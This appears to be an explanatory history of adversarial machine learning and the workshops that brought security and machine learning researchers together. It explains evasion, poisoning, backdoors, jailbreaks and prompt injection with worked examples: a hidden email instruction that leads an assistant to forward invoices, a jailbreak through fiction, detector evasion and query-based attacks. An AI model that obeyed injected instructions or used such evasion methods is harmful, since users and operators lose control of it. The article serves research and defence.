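# Workshops and conferences where security and machine learning researchers met over adversarial attacks

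## Two research communities and how they publish

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Spam filters, face-recognition locks and chatbots all learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An attacker who can tamper with the examples, or choose the inputs, can often make such a system fail in a way that benefits the attacker. Researchers in computer security and in machine learning both work on the problem. Security researchers have long dealt with opponents who change their methods as soon as a defender installs something new. In machine learning, interest grew in the 2010s after researchers noticed that accurate image classifiers gave wrong answers on altered pictures that looked unchanged to a person. The two groups have separate conferences and judge papers differently.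 The AISec workshop has brought some of them together since 2008, and the Deep Learning and Security Workshop has done so since 2018. The subject has had its own conference, SaTML, since 2023.

### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. For example, a spammer who finds that a filter gives heavy weight to the word "lottery" might write "l0ttery" instead and pad the message with ordinary office prose. If a slight, deliberate change makes the model give the wrong result, researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

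A poisoning attack happens earlier and changes the training data. Suppose the same sender opens several hundred mail accounts, sends junk to all of them and marks every message as "not spam". The provider trains the next version of its filter on those reports, and the junk gets through without disguise.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a face-recognition lock might work properly except that it opens for any stranger wearing a certain pair of yellow glasses. The attacker might have planted this by poisoning the training data, adding a few dozen photographs of people in the glasses labelled with the owner's name, or by altering the model file directly before passing it on. Ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor, because nobody in the test photographs wears the glasses.

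The remaining two attacks concern language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. If the model refuses to give the recipe for a poison, for example, the user might ask for a scene in a novel in which a chemist teaches the recipe to an apprentice. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker puts instructions in text that the model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, an assistant that sorts a person's email might open a message that contains, in white letters on a white background, an order to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and then forward them.

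### The formula for an adversarial example

Most papers on evasion start from one optimization problem. Let x be the input, written as a list of numbers, let y be its correct label, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change d that solves:

maximize L(x + d, y) over d, subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every input i

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss while the data stay fixed. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The bound e keeps the change small by limiting how much any single input value can change. Researchers also use bounds on the total change or on the number of values that change.

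A linear classifier with four inputs is small enough to work by hand. Take a picture of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a classifier that computes the score

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄

and answers "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The picture x = (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) shows a cat. Its score is 1.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.5, so the classifier gets it right. With the usual logistic loss, which for a cat is ln(1 + exp(−s)), the loss is about 0.47.

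Now let e = 0.1. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker wants the lowest score within reach. Because the score is a sum, the attacker can choose the change to each pixel separately, darkening pixels with positive weights by 0.1 and brightening those with negative weights by the same amount. That gives d = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) and the new picture (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5). The score is now 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.3, the loss is about 0.85, and the classifier's output is "dog". The score fell by e times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so any e above 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625 would have changed the label.

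Random noise of the same size does far less. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by 0.1, the answer would flip in only 2 of the 16 possible cases. The gap widens with the number of inputs. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. If each has a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and changes by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the score moves by about 5.9 in the worst direction, while coin-toss changes typically move it by about 0.015. This is one reason to expect any linear model with many inputs to be vulnerable to small, deliberate changes. Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how much of their vulnerability the same arithmetic explains.

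There is also no one-line solution for a deep network. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They then take a small step in that direction, trim the result back to within e of the original, and repeat. This search often finds a d that works, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. A researcher who reports that a defence survived an attack has shown only that this particular search failed.

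The formula fits images better than it fits much of what security researchers protect. For a photograph, keeping e small is a sensible way to require that a person would not notice the change. A malware writer does not need to keep a program's bytes nearly the same, but the altered program must still run and do its damage.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the example, the attacker wanted any wrong answer, knew all four weights, and could change every pixel by up to 0.1. A claim that a defence "works" has no definite meaning until its author has chosen all three.

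An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, but this restriction protects the model less than it seems to. Suppose the four-pixel classifier returns its score. The attacker submits the cat and gets 0.50, then brightens the first pixel by 0.01 and gets 0.52, so the first weight is 2. Five queries recover all four weights, and the attacker can then proceed as before. If the classifier returns only the word "cat" or "dog", the attacker needs many more queries to find where the answer changes. The attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data and attack that, since adversarial examples made for one model often work on another.

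In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the particular defence. Suppose the owner of the classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. An attacker who probes in steps of 0.01 now gets 0.50 every time and concludes that no pixel matters. A white-box attacker who follows the gradient also fails, because rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The defence looks perfect against both attacks, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can probe in steps of 0.1 and recover the weights as easily as before. The adversarial picture (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) passes through the rounding unchanged, so it still works, and the defence has only made it harder to find with the usual methods.

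Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows the defence. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtains the whole system apart from the key. Designs leak when employees change jobs or customers take products apart, and a stolen design is much harder to replace than a stolen key. Secrecy is also impractical in academic work, because a defence that depends on it stops being safe once its inventor publishes the paper.

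A fair objection is that white-box tests exaggerate the danger. Someone trying to fool a bank's fraud model cannot see its weights and may lose the account after a few failed attempts, so a white-box test may count against a cheap defence that would stop most real fraud. The usual reply is that a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker also holds against an ignorant one, while the reverse is not necessarily true. Security researchers also study weaker attackers. For example, the NDSS Symposium, a security conference, accepted a paper for 2026 by Zixuan Liu and colleagues on evading detectors of malicious network traffic with "hard-label" black-box access, which means the attacker sees only the detector's final answer.

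### Conferences, workshops and archival publication

In most sciences, the journal article is the main publication, and a conference talk publicizes it. Computer scientists mostly treat the conference paper as the main publication. They send full papers to a conference, several reviewers assess each one, and the organizers publish the accepted papers as proceedings. The main attraction is speed. In one review round for its 2026 security symposium, USENIX, an association for computer systems research, took submissions early in the year and sent out decisions on 14 May, and the meeting opened on 12 August. An accepted paper also gets an audience, since USENIX requires at least one author to register and present it.

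The drawback of conference publishing is its fixed timetable. Some authors complained in 2025 that they could not answer objections that area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommend a decision, had raised on their own. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), giving authors a fair chance to reply would have added weeks to the reviewing and derailed the planning of the conference. Journals, by contrast, accept papers on a rolling schedule, and NeurIPS (2026) has set up a journal track so that journal papers can also reach an audience at the conference. The track has 88 papers in 2026, compared with the 5,290 that the conference itself accepted in 2025.

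A workshop is a smaller meeting on one subject, usually attached to a conference and lasting a day. The 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy ran from 18 to 20 May and held its workshops on 21 May. Workshops are easier to start than conferences, but organizers still have to compete for a place. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals and accepted 102, about the same acceptance rate as for papers. At least two reviewers assessed each proposal on its scientific merit and the quality of its organizers and speakers. Organizers of an accepted workshop who want papers issue their own call for them, so they can choose whom to reach. One of the 102 workshops, on the foundations of language model security, falls within the subject of adversarial attacks.

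Archival venues publish papers in formal proceedings, after which authors cannot publish the same work again elsewhere. The main conferences are archival. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, for example, puts accepted papers in its proceedings and also releases them in the IEEE Computer Society's digital library as soon as authors submit the final version. Workshops may or may not be archival, so publishing a paper at one does not always prevent its author from publishing it elsewhere.

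Consider a doctoral student who has a new attack in June and experiments on only one model. At a non-archival workshop she can show the result, hear what is wrong with it, and send a fuller paper to a conference some months later. An archival workshop gives her a reviewed publication that others can cite and a hiring committee can count, but it uses the result up: she needs substantial new material before a conference will take a further paper on it. A non-archival workshop therefore suits work in progress, and it also lets someone from the other field try out an idea there at little risk. Archival workshops suit a modest result that is already complete. They also leave a better record, since proceedings stay in a library while the website of a non-archival workshop may vanish within a few years. (A preprint, which an author posts online without review, normally counts as neither.)

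### The main conferences and their size

Machine learning has three main conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All three have grown. NeurIPS had 1,354 attendees in 2010 and about 26,000 registrations in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). ICML had 2,429 attendees in 2017, and in 2026 its in-person places sold out for the first time (ICML, 2026). ICLR grew from 1,950 attendees in 2018 to nearly 10,000 (ICLR, 2026). The next NeurIPS is scheduled for 6 to 13 December 2026 in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026).

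| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted | Attendance | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | about 26,000 | 63 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% | 22,789 on opening day | 44 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% | 9,954 | 40 |

Attendance figures include people who took part online. ICLR (2026) reported that it accepted 39% of the papers that received a decision in its 2026 reviewing. That rate excludes 5,042 papers that authors withdrew before a decision.

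Computer security has four main conferences. The oldest is the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which has met since 1980. The others are the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They are also growing, and the organizers of the IEEE symposium cited limits of space and cost when they announced changes to the 2026 event. But they are still much smaller than the machine learning conferences. NDSS accepted 265 papers for 2026, on topics from Wi-Fi to messaging apps, while each of the machine learning conferences accepted about twenty times as many or more.

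Subject matter no longer separates the two sides very well. The NDSS list for 2026 has papers on backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and researchers from security institutes appear at machine learning conferences. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, lists 16 papers at ICML 2026. In one of them, masking five of the components that route data inside a language model raised the success rate of harmful requests more than fourfold, to 79%. But most of the 16 are about training algorithms, graph data or images of tissue and have little to do with attackers, so counting affiliations overstates how much security research reaches a machine learning audience.

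Some barriers between the two fields are formal. The chairs at USENIX Security may reject a paper without full review if it lacks a clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems. A paper proving how far a small change in input can move a network's output would suit ICML but might never reach a reviewer at USENIX Security. Reviewers in the two fields also apply different standards. Each of the machine learning conferences has more than 5,000 papers a year, so researchers are unlikely to come across the other field's work just by keeping up with their own.

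## Meetings outside the yearly workshop series

Between 2007 and 2026, organizers who knew both fields held several meetings to bring security and machine learning researchers together without requiring them to get a paper past unfamiliar reviewers first. Some meetings were by invitation only. The first meeting was about spam, malware and network intrusions. At the most recent, most speakers talked about language models and the software agents built on them.

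### Whistler, 2007

NIPS held its 2007 workshops on 7 and 8 December at Whistler/Blackcomb, a ski resort in Canada. Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, and Pavel Laskov of the Fraunhofer FIRST institute and the University of Tübingen in Germany organized one of them. In a short announcement, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* (NIPS, 2007), they asked whether different security applications had common problems and solutions, and whether machine learning could work well at all against people who tamper with the training data and keep changing their attacks. They also hoped to start a dialogue between security and machine learning researchers. Both groups already worked on security applications, so only the rest of the NIPS audience needed persuading.

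A workshop suited such broad questions because its organizers did not need a result to present. In a *CALL FOR WORKSHOP PROPOSALS* from around the same time, NIPS said it preferred workshops that tried to set an agenda over those "merely reporting new results". It also favoured interdisciplinary workshops and warned against schedules such as ten 15-minute talks in a row. Lippmann and Laskov's programme is hard to reconstruct. It included Ahmed, Feamster and Gray's *Learning To Predict Bad Behavior* (2008), which a University of Maryland catalogue now lists as a journal article.

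The workshop's most visible result was a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. Less than seven weeks after the meeting, Laskov (2008) invited papers for it in *CfP* and especially encouraged workshop participants to send full versions of their work. He wrote that earlier research had mostly described either algorithms that were robust in certain situations or attacks on particular applications, and that further progress needed a more general theory. He asked, for example, how much effort an attacker needs to evade a model and how much accuracy a defender might have to give up for robustness. He planned to make final decisions by 22 August 2008, but the issue did not come out until 2010.

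It contained four research papers. In one, a group from Berkeley sorted attacks on learning systems into classes, worked out how each class affects the costs of attacker and defender, and applied the scheme to the popular spam filter SpamBayes. Another was about training classifiers that still work when some of their inputs are missing or corrupted. The other two were about programs that rewrite malicious code so that scanners no longer recognize it, and web pages built to climb search engine rankings. It is unclear how many of the four began as talks at Whistler. Later authors have cited the workshop as evidence that the field was well established before researchers found adversarial examples in deep networks. The AISec workshop began the following year, though not necessarily as a result.

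### Dagstuhl, 2012

Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar, two of the Berkeley researchers behind the SpamBayes study, organized a longer meeting in September 2012 with Laskov and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari. Blaine Nelson, another author of that study, coordinated it. The meeting took place at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre where small groups of computer scientists stay for several days by invitation. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) lists 29 participants, including Lippmann. Ten came from the organizers' universities, with four from Cagliari and three each from Berkeley and Tübingen.

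The participant list gives employers, not fields, but researchers from both security and machine learning attended. Felix Freiling of Erlangen and Robert Krawczyk of the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, came from security, while Tobias Scheffer of Potsdam and Christos Dimitrakakis of EPFL in Lausanne came from machine learning. Others, such as Laskov and Konrad Rieck of Göttingen, already worked in both fields, so an exact count of each group would mean little. Three participants worked for companies, namely Google, Microsoft and SoundCloud.

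The week-long meeting had time for 22 invited talks and three working groups, which discussed how security practitioners used machine learning, how to make learning itself secure, and which future applications might need secure learning. Participants repeatedly raised the concern that people in security were uneasy about machine learning and reluctant to use it. They thought that methods would have to become easier to inspect and interpret before practitioners trusted them. They also discussed how a human operator might guide the learning and prevent unintended consequences, and noted that the field needed a proper definition of "secure" for a learning system and benchmarks to measure it. A paper submitted to NIPS or CCS on these concerns alone would have contained no new method or attack.

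After a meeting at Dagstuhl, the organizers, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013), published a manifesto titled *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*. They wrote that adversaries evade learning systems by changing their behaviour, and that researchers had done little work on methods that provably resist this. They recommended developing new formal approaches with provable security guarantees and continuing work on older problems such as detecting attacks and analysing malware. They also listed applications outside computer security that might face similar problems, including social media spam, plagiarism detection, copyright enforcement and computer vision. Joseph and colleagues described the talks and working groups in a separate report with the same title.

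Computer vision appeared near the end of that list, mainly because of biometrics such as face recognition, but it soon became the field's main subject. Goodfellow's (2017) timeline of the research, in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, placed two advances in 2013, the year the manifesto came out. Christian Szegedy and colleagues fooled image classifiers with changes that people could not see, and Battista Biggio of Cagliari, who had been at Dagstuhl, published attacks that fooled neural networks. It is unknown whether the week at Dagstuhl helped Biggio's work. The manifesto's main request remained open for a long time, and participants at a later Dagstuhl seminar were still asking whether anyone could formalize "adversarial robustness" and what guarantees to expect.

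### Stanford, 2017

The next meeting was a one-day workshop on adversarial machine learning, held at Stanford on 14 September 2017 with support from the US Army Research Office. Patrick McDaniel of Penn State and Dan Boneh of Stanford organized it with Kamalika Chaudhuri, David Evans, Somesh Jha, Dawn Song and Ananthram Swami. The morning speakers were Ian Goodfellow of Google, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Nicolas Papernot of Penn State, Aleksander Madry of MIT and Tian Pham of the Army Research Laboratory. Song and Evans spoke at the end of the afternoon.

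In between, the participants split into discussion groups. In their opening slides, *Welcome*, McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues (2017) banned presentations from these sessions, asked people to limit self-promotion and let them move between groups. They had collected the topics from the attendees, and they asked every group to identify the key challenges and research areas. Each session lasted about half an hour.

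| Discussion topic | Leaders on the slides |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Jha, Papernot |
| Measuring and achieving resilience | Evans, Grosse |
| Fairness | Chaudhuri, second place open |
| Autonomous cyber defence | Swami, Grosse |
| Adversarial reinforcement learning | Wellman, further places open |
| Attacks on training | Boneh, further places open |

Goodfellow's opening talk was narrower than these topics. He covered poisoning, the privacy of training data and model theft, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, but he spent most of his slides on adversarial examples, and most of those were pictures. He also reported a "success", with a question mark after the word. Madry's group had trained a model for handwritten digits on adversarial examples and challenged others to break it, and even strong white-box attacks had not raised its error rate above 12%.

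In *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (2017), Evans compared adversarial machine learning unfavorably with older parts of security. Cryptographers require proofs and aim for systems in which a random guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸. For system security, he put the probability at 1 in 2³² and called proofs common. For adversarial machine learning, he put it between 1 in 2¹¹ and 1 in 2⁶. Proofs were rare in the field, five years after the participants at Dagstuhl had asked for them.

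Evans then presented his own group's defence, along with evidence against it. The defence, feature squeezing, simplifies an input, for example by rounding the brightness of each pixel, and raises an alarm if this changes the model's output too much. On handwritten digits it caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples and raised false alarms on about 4% of legitimate pictures. But when attackers included the check in their search for adversarial examples, using an approach from a security workshop the month before, they succeeded 64% of the time when any wrong answer would do. Evans suggested that a defender could respond by choosing the simplification at random, and asked whether this was the start of an arms race.

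Evans also showed how the problem differs for malware. His group wrote a program that made random changes to malicious PDF files and ran each variant on a virtual machine to check that it was still malicious. The program kept the variants that the classifier rated most harmless and changed them again. A single insertion was enough to disguise 162 of 500 files. Retraining one classifier on the disguised files didn't solve the problem, because after two rounds it flagged 85% of the harmless files in one test collection. Evans ended with open questions, including whether classifiers would ever meet the standards of cryptography.

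The slides of some talks are still online, but much less record of the discussions survives. McDaniel and colleagues told participants they would try to write up the main points over the following weeks and email everyone a reference to the result. No public copy seems to exist, so outsiders cannot tell what the groups concluded. People may speak more freely about what they do not know when a session has no papers or presentations, but only those who attend can use what they say.

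All the organizers except Swami later joined the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which McDaniel led with a five-year, $9.98 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. Penn State's announcement of the grant does not mention the workshop. The organizers may have met there to prepare the center, or they may have applied together because they already knew each other. There is also no evidence that the workshop influenced the NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security that December, although *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, by Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues, lists Song as an organizer of that workshop too.

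### Stanford, 2026

Boneh returned to the subject with a meeting at Stanford from 23 to 25 June 2026. The organizers describe it as a "new annual conference" in Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026). The 2017 workshop had the same host but a different name, sponsor and format. A programme committee chose talks on what it considered the year's most important results, and the organizers have asked for nominations for the next meeting.

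Stanford Security Lab (2026) scheduled 29 talks, in addition to a session in which anyone could speak for five minutes without slides.

| Session | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Ben Nassi (Tel Aviv), Milad Nasr (Anthropic) |
| Securing agents | Johann Rehberger (Embrace The Red), Illia Polosukhin (Near.ai) |
| Trojans in machine learning | Florian Tramèr (ETH), Kristopher Reese (Hood College) |
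| AI on the web | Beliz Kaleli (Palo Alto Networks), Kaiyuan Zhang (Perplexity AI and Purdue), Yisroel Mirsky (Ben-Gurion) |
| Countermeasures | Seongbin Park (UCLA), Neha Sharma and Nicolas Lidzborski (Google Workspace) |
| Reports from the trenches | Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell (OpenAI), Nicolas Papernot (Toronto) |
| Lightning talks | Open to all |
| Automatic vulnerability detection | Quang Luong (Calif.IO), Neil Perry (Princeton), Andy Zhang (Berkeley and Stanford) |
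| Datasets and benchmarks | Giancarlo Pellegrino (CISPA), Qiusi Zhan (UIUC), Xiaohan Fu (Gray Swan) |
| Safety (two sessions) | Anupam Datta (Snowflake), Giles Edkins and Joe Needham (MATS), Vitaly Shmatikov (Cornell Tech), Owain Evans (Berkeley and Truthful AI), Jerry Wei (Anthropic) |
| Failure modes | Nicholas Carlini (Anthropic), John Sotiropoulos (Deep Cyber and OWASP), Edoardo Debenedetti (ETH and AI Security) |
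| Plugins and skills | Yigitcan Kaya (UC Santa Barbara), Samuel Judson (Trail of Bits) |

The subject had changed almost completely since 2017. Nine titles contain the words "prompt injection", and twelve contain "agent", "agents" or "agentic". An agent here is a program in which a language model takes actions such as browsing the web or running code, so a successful attacker can make it take actions as well as give a wrong answer. Papernot, who had also spoken at the 2017 workshop, gave a keynote on computer worms that use AI agents to adapt. No title mentions an image classifier, and the only one about pictures concerns fake photos with digital signatures. Privacy and fairness, which had their own discussion groups in 2017, had no session.

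Some older concerns remained. One session covered trojans, also called backdoors, and Nasr spoke about adaptive attacks that get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, much as attackers had got past feature squeezing. The shift away from images was probably smaller among researchers as a whole than in the programme, because the committee was looking for real-world topics and much of the work on image classifiers uses standard test collections.

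The format let people present findings they had not written up as papers. Stanford Security Lab links papers for 18 of the 29 talks. Of the other eleven, seven came from speakers who worked only for companies, including Spânu and Shadwell's talk on real-world attacks on agents and Sharma and Lidzborski's on Google's layered defence against prompt injection. Engineers at such companies see attacks that university researchers cannot observe, and they may not have the time or permission to write them up for reviewers. Without papers, however, outsiders have little to check their claims against. The organizers put recordings of every talk except Carlini's keynote online, so there is a much fuller record of this meeting than of the 2017 discussions. The meeting is too recent to know what research came out of it.

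## The ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec)

AISec has met every year since 2008 alongside CCS, one of the four main security conferences. Anyone can submit a paper, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs CCS, publishes the accepted papers in archival proceedings. The programmes are therefore a good record of what interested people working between security and machine learning. Most early papers used machine learning to detect malware and intruders. Attacks on machine learning itself became a main subject in the 2010s, and by 2025 many of the papers on these attacks were about language models.

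### The first workshops

The first AISec took place in Alexandria, Virginia, on 27 October 2008. Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon edited the proceedings for that year and the next. In the welcome message of ACM's *AISec '09* (2009), the organizers said the workshop's mission was to stimulate collaboration between the security and AI communities. They believed this was the best way to gain the security and privacy benefits of all the information that had become available. They seem to have been thinking mainly of what AI could do for security, since they highlighted privacy on social networks, malware, network attacks and reputation systems.

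The 2008 workshop accepted nine of 20 submissions, according to ACM. The programme, listed in the computer science bibliography dblp as *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008), had two keynotes, seven research papers and two position papers, which argue for a view or a research direction. One research paper proposed a more general form of CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to tell people from programs. Another was about software that learns a user's security and privacy rules while leaving the user in control. Most of the others were about detecting malware, worms or floods of hostile traffic. Laskov, who had organized the Whistler workshop the year before, co-wrote one on anomaly detection. Only one of the nine papers, a position paper from Berkeley, was mainly about attacks on learning systems.

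In 2009, seven of the ten accepted papers appeared in sessions for position papers. One of the seven was a proposal to describe a deployed model and the attacker's limits formally, then compute the best attack within those limits. Researchers studying adversarial examples later did much the same with images.

AISec became more selective because submissions increased. It accepted 10 of 15 submissions in 2010, or 67%, and 9 of 32 in 2018, or 28%, which is close to the recent rates at the main machine learning conferences. The number of accepted papers stayed between 9 and 12 in all nine years for which ACM gives figures. According to dblp's *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)*, the proceedings put "Security" before "Artificial Intelligence" in the workshop's name until 2012 and after it from 2013.

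### How the Berkeley group described attacks on learning

*Open Problems in the Security of Learning*, a 2008 Berkeley position paper by Marco Barreno and seven colleagues, proposed three directions for research: proving limits on how far an attacker can influence a learning system, working out how much each kind of information or control is worth to the attacker, and developing learning methods that withstand attack. Three of the colleagues, Joseph, Nelson and Tygar, later helped run the week at Dagstuhl.

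Suppose a monitoring program learns a server's average number of requests per minute over ten days, then raises an alarm at twice that number. If normal traffic is 100 requests per minute, the alarm should go off at 200. An attacker who pushes traffic to 1,100 on just one of the ten days raises the average to 200 and the alarm level to 400. The attacker's influence has no limit, since a day at 10,100 would raise the average to 1,100. If the program uses the median instead, the learned value stays at 100 as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the days.

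However, if the server is always busy at weekends for legitimate reasons, those days barely affect the median either, and the alarm goes off every Saturday. Robust statistics, which covers methods that limit the effect of a few bad data points, is still on AISec's list of topics in 2026.

Several of the same authors returned to AISec with *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang and colleagues, 2011), in which they classified attacks by three questions.

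| Question | Answer | Example with a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker influence? | Causative: the training data | The sender marks junk as "not spam" before the next training |
| | Exploratory: only what goes into the trained model | The sender writes "l0ttery" |
| What goes wrong? | Integrity: something harmful gets through | Junk reaches the inbox |
| | Availability: the system makes so many mistakes that it is useless | The filter blocks so much real mail that its owner turns it off |
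| | Privacy: the attacker learns a secret | The attacker finds out what other users' mail contains |
| How specific is the attack? | Targeted: it concerns particular inputs | The filter blocks one company's bid for a contract |
| | Indiscriminate: any input will do | The filter blocks all kinds of mail |

The answers combine into twelve kinds of attack, some of them easy to overlook. For example, an attacker can fill junk mail with ordinary office words. Recipients correctly mark it as spam, so the filter learns to treat those words as suspicious and starts to block real mail. This is a causative attack on availability. Because the users' labels are all correct, a defender who only looks for false labels in the training data would miss it.

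### The workshop in the middle of the 2010s

In *7th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2014), the workshop's organizers wrote that security researchers often treated machine learning as a black box for solving problems, while learning researchers seldom considered security when designing their algorithms. They called AISec the only long-running venue for the subject and said that interest had grown since the Dagstuhl meeting. A summary of the workshop three years later, *10th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2017)* (2017), repeats the complaint in almost the same words, either because little had changed or because the text was reused.

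The 2014 organizers especially wanted papers on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a published result. One paper in dblp's *AISec@CCS 2014* (2014) covered a related topic, randomized response, which is an old method for asking embarrassing questions. In its simplest form, each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that a person's true answer is yes, but the overall share can still be estimated. If 40% of a large group say "yes", the true share is about 30%.

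In its call for papers, AISec (2017) invited research papers, position papers and systematization papers, which organize existing work. It also offered five-minute "lightning" talks on unfinished work and accepted presentation-only papers. The presentation-only option suited machine learning researchers who wanted a security audience but planned to publish at NIPS or ICML, since publishing in the AISec proceedings would have prevented them from publishing the same result there. Of the 29 members of the programme committee, 11 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

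The group doing this work was still small. Biggio, who had given the keynote in 2014, helped organize the 2017 workshop and co-wrote one of its papers. Four other people with papers at the workshop sat on its committee: Nicholas Carlini of Berkeley, Luis Muñoz-González of Imperial College London, Fabio Roli of Cagliari and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Vanderbilt University.

### Detectors for adversarial examples

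In 2017, several research groups were trying to detect adversarial examples instead of making classifiers resist them. A detector is an additional check that flags inputs that look manipulated, so that the system can refuse to answer. This seemed easier because a detector does not have to identify what the picture shows. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed detectors and defeated all of them.

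Some of the detectors used a second neural network trained on both clean and manipulated pictures, as in a paper that Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues had published at ICLR that year. Others compared the statistics of the pixels or of the values inside the network. Still others blurred the picture slightly, or switched off parts of the network at random, and checked whether the output changed. Carlini and Wagner considered attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew its method but not its trained weights, and attackers who knew everything about it.

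For an attacker who knows about the detector, the basic approach is to include it in the search for an adversarial example:

minimize size(d) + c · [F(x + d) + G(x + d)] over d

Here x is the original picture and d is the change. F is zero once the classifier gives the wrong answer and otherwise grows with how strongly the classifier favors the right one. G does the same for the detector, reaching zero once there is no alarm. The number c sets the weight of these two goals relative to keeping the change small. Without G, this is an ordinary evasion attack. The hard part is finding a G for each detector that gives the search a useful direction, so the paper needed new loss functions.

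The four-pixel classifier, which answers "cat" when s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ is positive, is enough to show how this works. The attacker turned the cat (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) into a "dog" by darkening pixels 1 and 3 and brightening pixels 2 and 4, each by 0.1. Suppose the defender notices this pattern, computes

u = x₂ + x₄ − x₁ − x₃

and raises an alarm whenever u is above −0.3. The original cat has u = −0.6 and passes. The manipulated picture has u = −0.2 and sets off the alarm.

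An attacker who knows the rule brightens pixel 3 instead of darkening it. The new picture is (0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5), and u is −0.4, so there is no alarm. The score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.1, so the answer is still "dog". Pixel 3 has the smallest weight in the classifier, so changing it in the "wrong" direction does little to weaken the attack. The detector relied on a pattern produced by one attack, which the attacker could avoid producing.

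Carlini and Wagner drew the same conclusion about the real detectors, whose inventors had mistaken properties of particular attacks for properties of all adversarial examples. Attackers needed slightly larger changes to get past the detectors on simple pictures, such as handwritten digits, but the changes remained invisible on more complex pictures. A defence that looks promising on digits may therefore be useless on photographs, so Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test on more than digits. They also recommended using strong attacks, including attackers who know the defence, reporting false alarms and releasing code.

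Defeating the ten detectors undercut their inventors' claim that they could recognize adversarial examples in general. It does not prove that every detector must fail, and a company might still find one useful against people who run a standard attack unchanged. The paper also shows the advantage of a venue between the fields, since a defence published at a machine learning conference in the spring got a security-style test at a security workshop in the autumn. Researchers went on to break many later defences in a similar way.

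### Attacks by query and by poisoned data

Two other papers listed in dblp's *10th AISec@CCS 2017* (2017) extended gradient-based attacks. One was *ZOO*, by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, which attacks a model that the attacker can only query. The usual method at the time was to attack a substitute model, but ZOO estimates the target's own gradient. The name stands for "zeroth order optimization", which uses only a function's values and not its slopes.

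To estimate the slope for input i, the attacker raises that input by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the results:

slope for input i ≈ [L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x − h·uᵢ)] / 2h

L is a loss that the attacker computes from the model's output scores, and uᵢ is a change of 1 in input i and 0 in every other input. The slopes of the four-pixel classifier's score are the same everywhere, so the attacker needs to measure them only once. In a deep network, they change from point to point, so the attacker has to measure them again after every step. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, measuring every slope once would take 301,056 queries, two for each number in the picture. ZOO reduces the number of queries by updating only a few inputs at a time and searching for changes at a lower resolution, but it can still need a great many.

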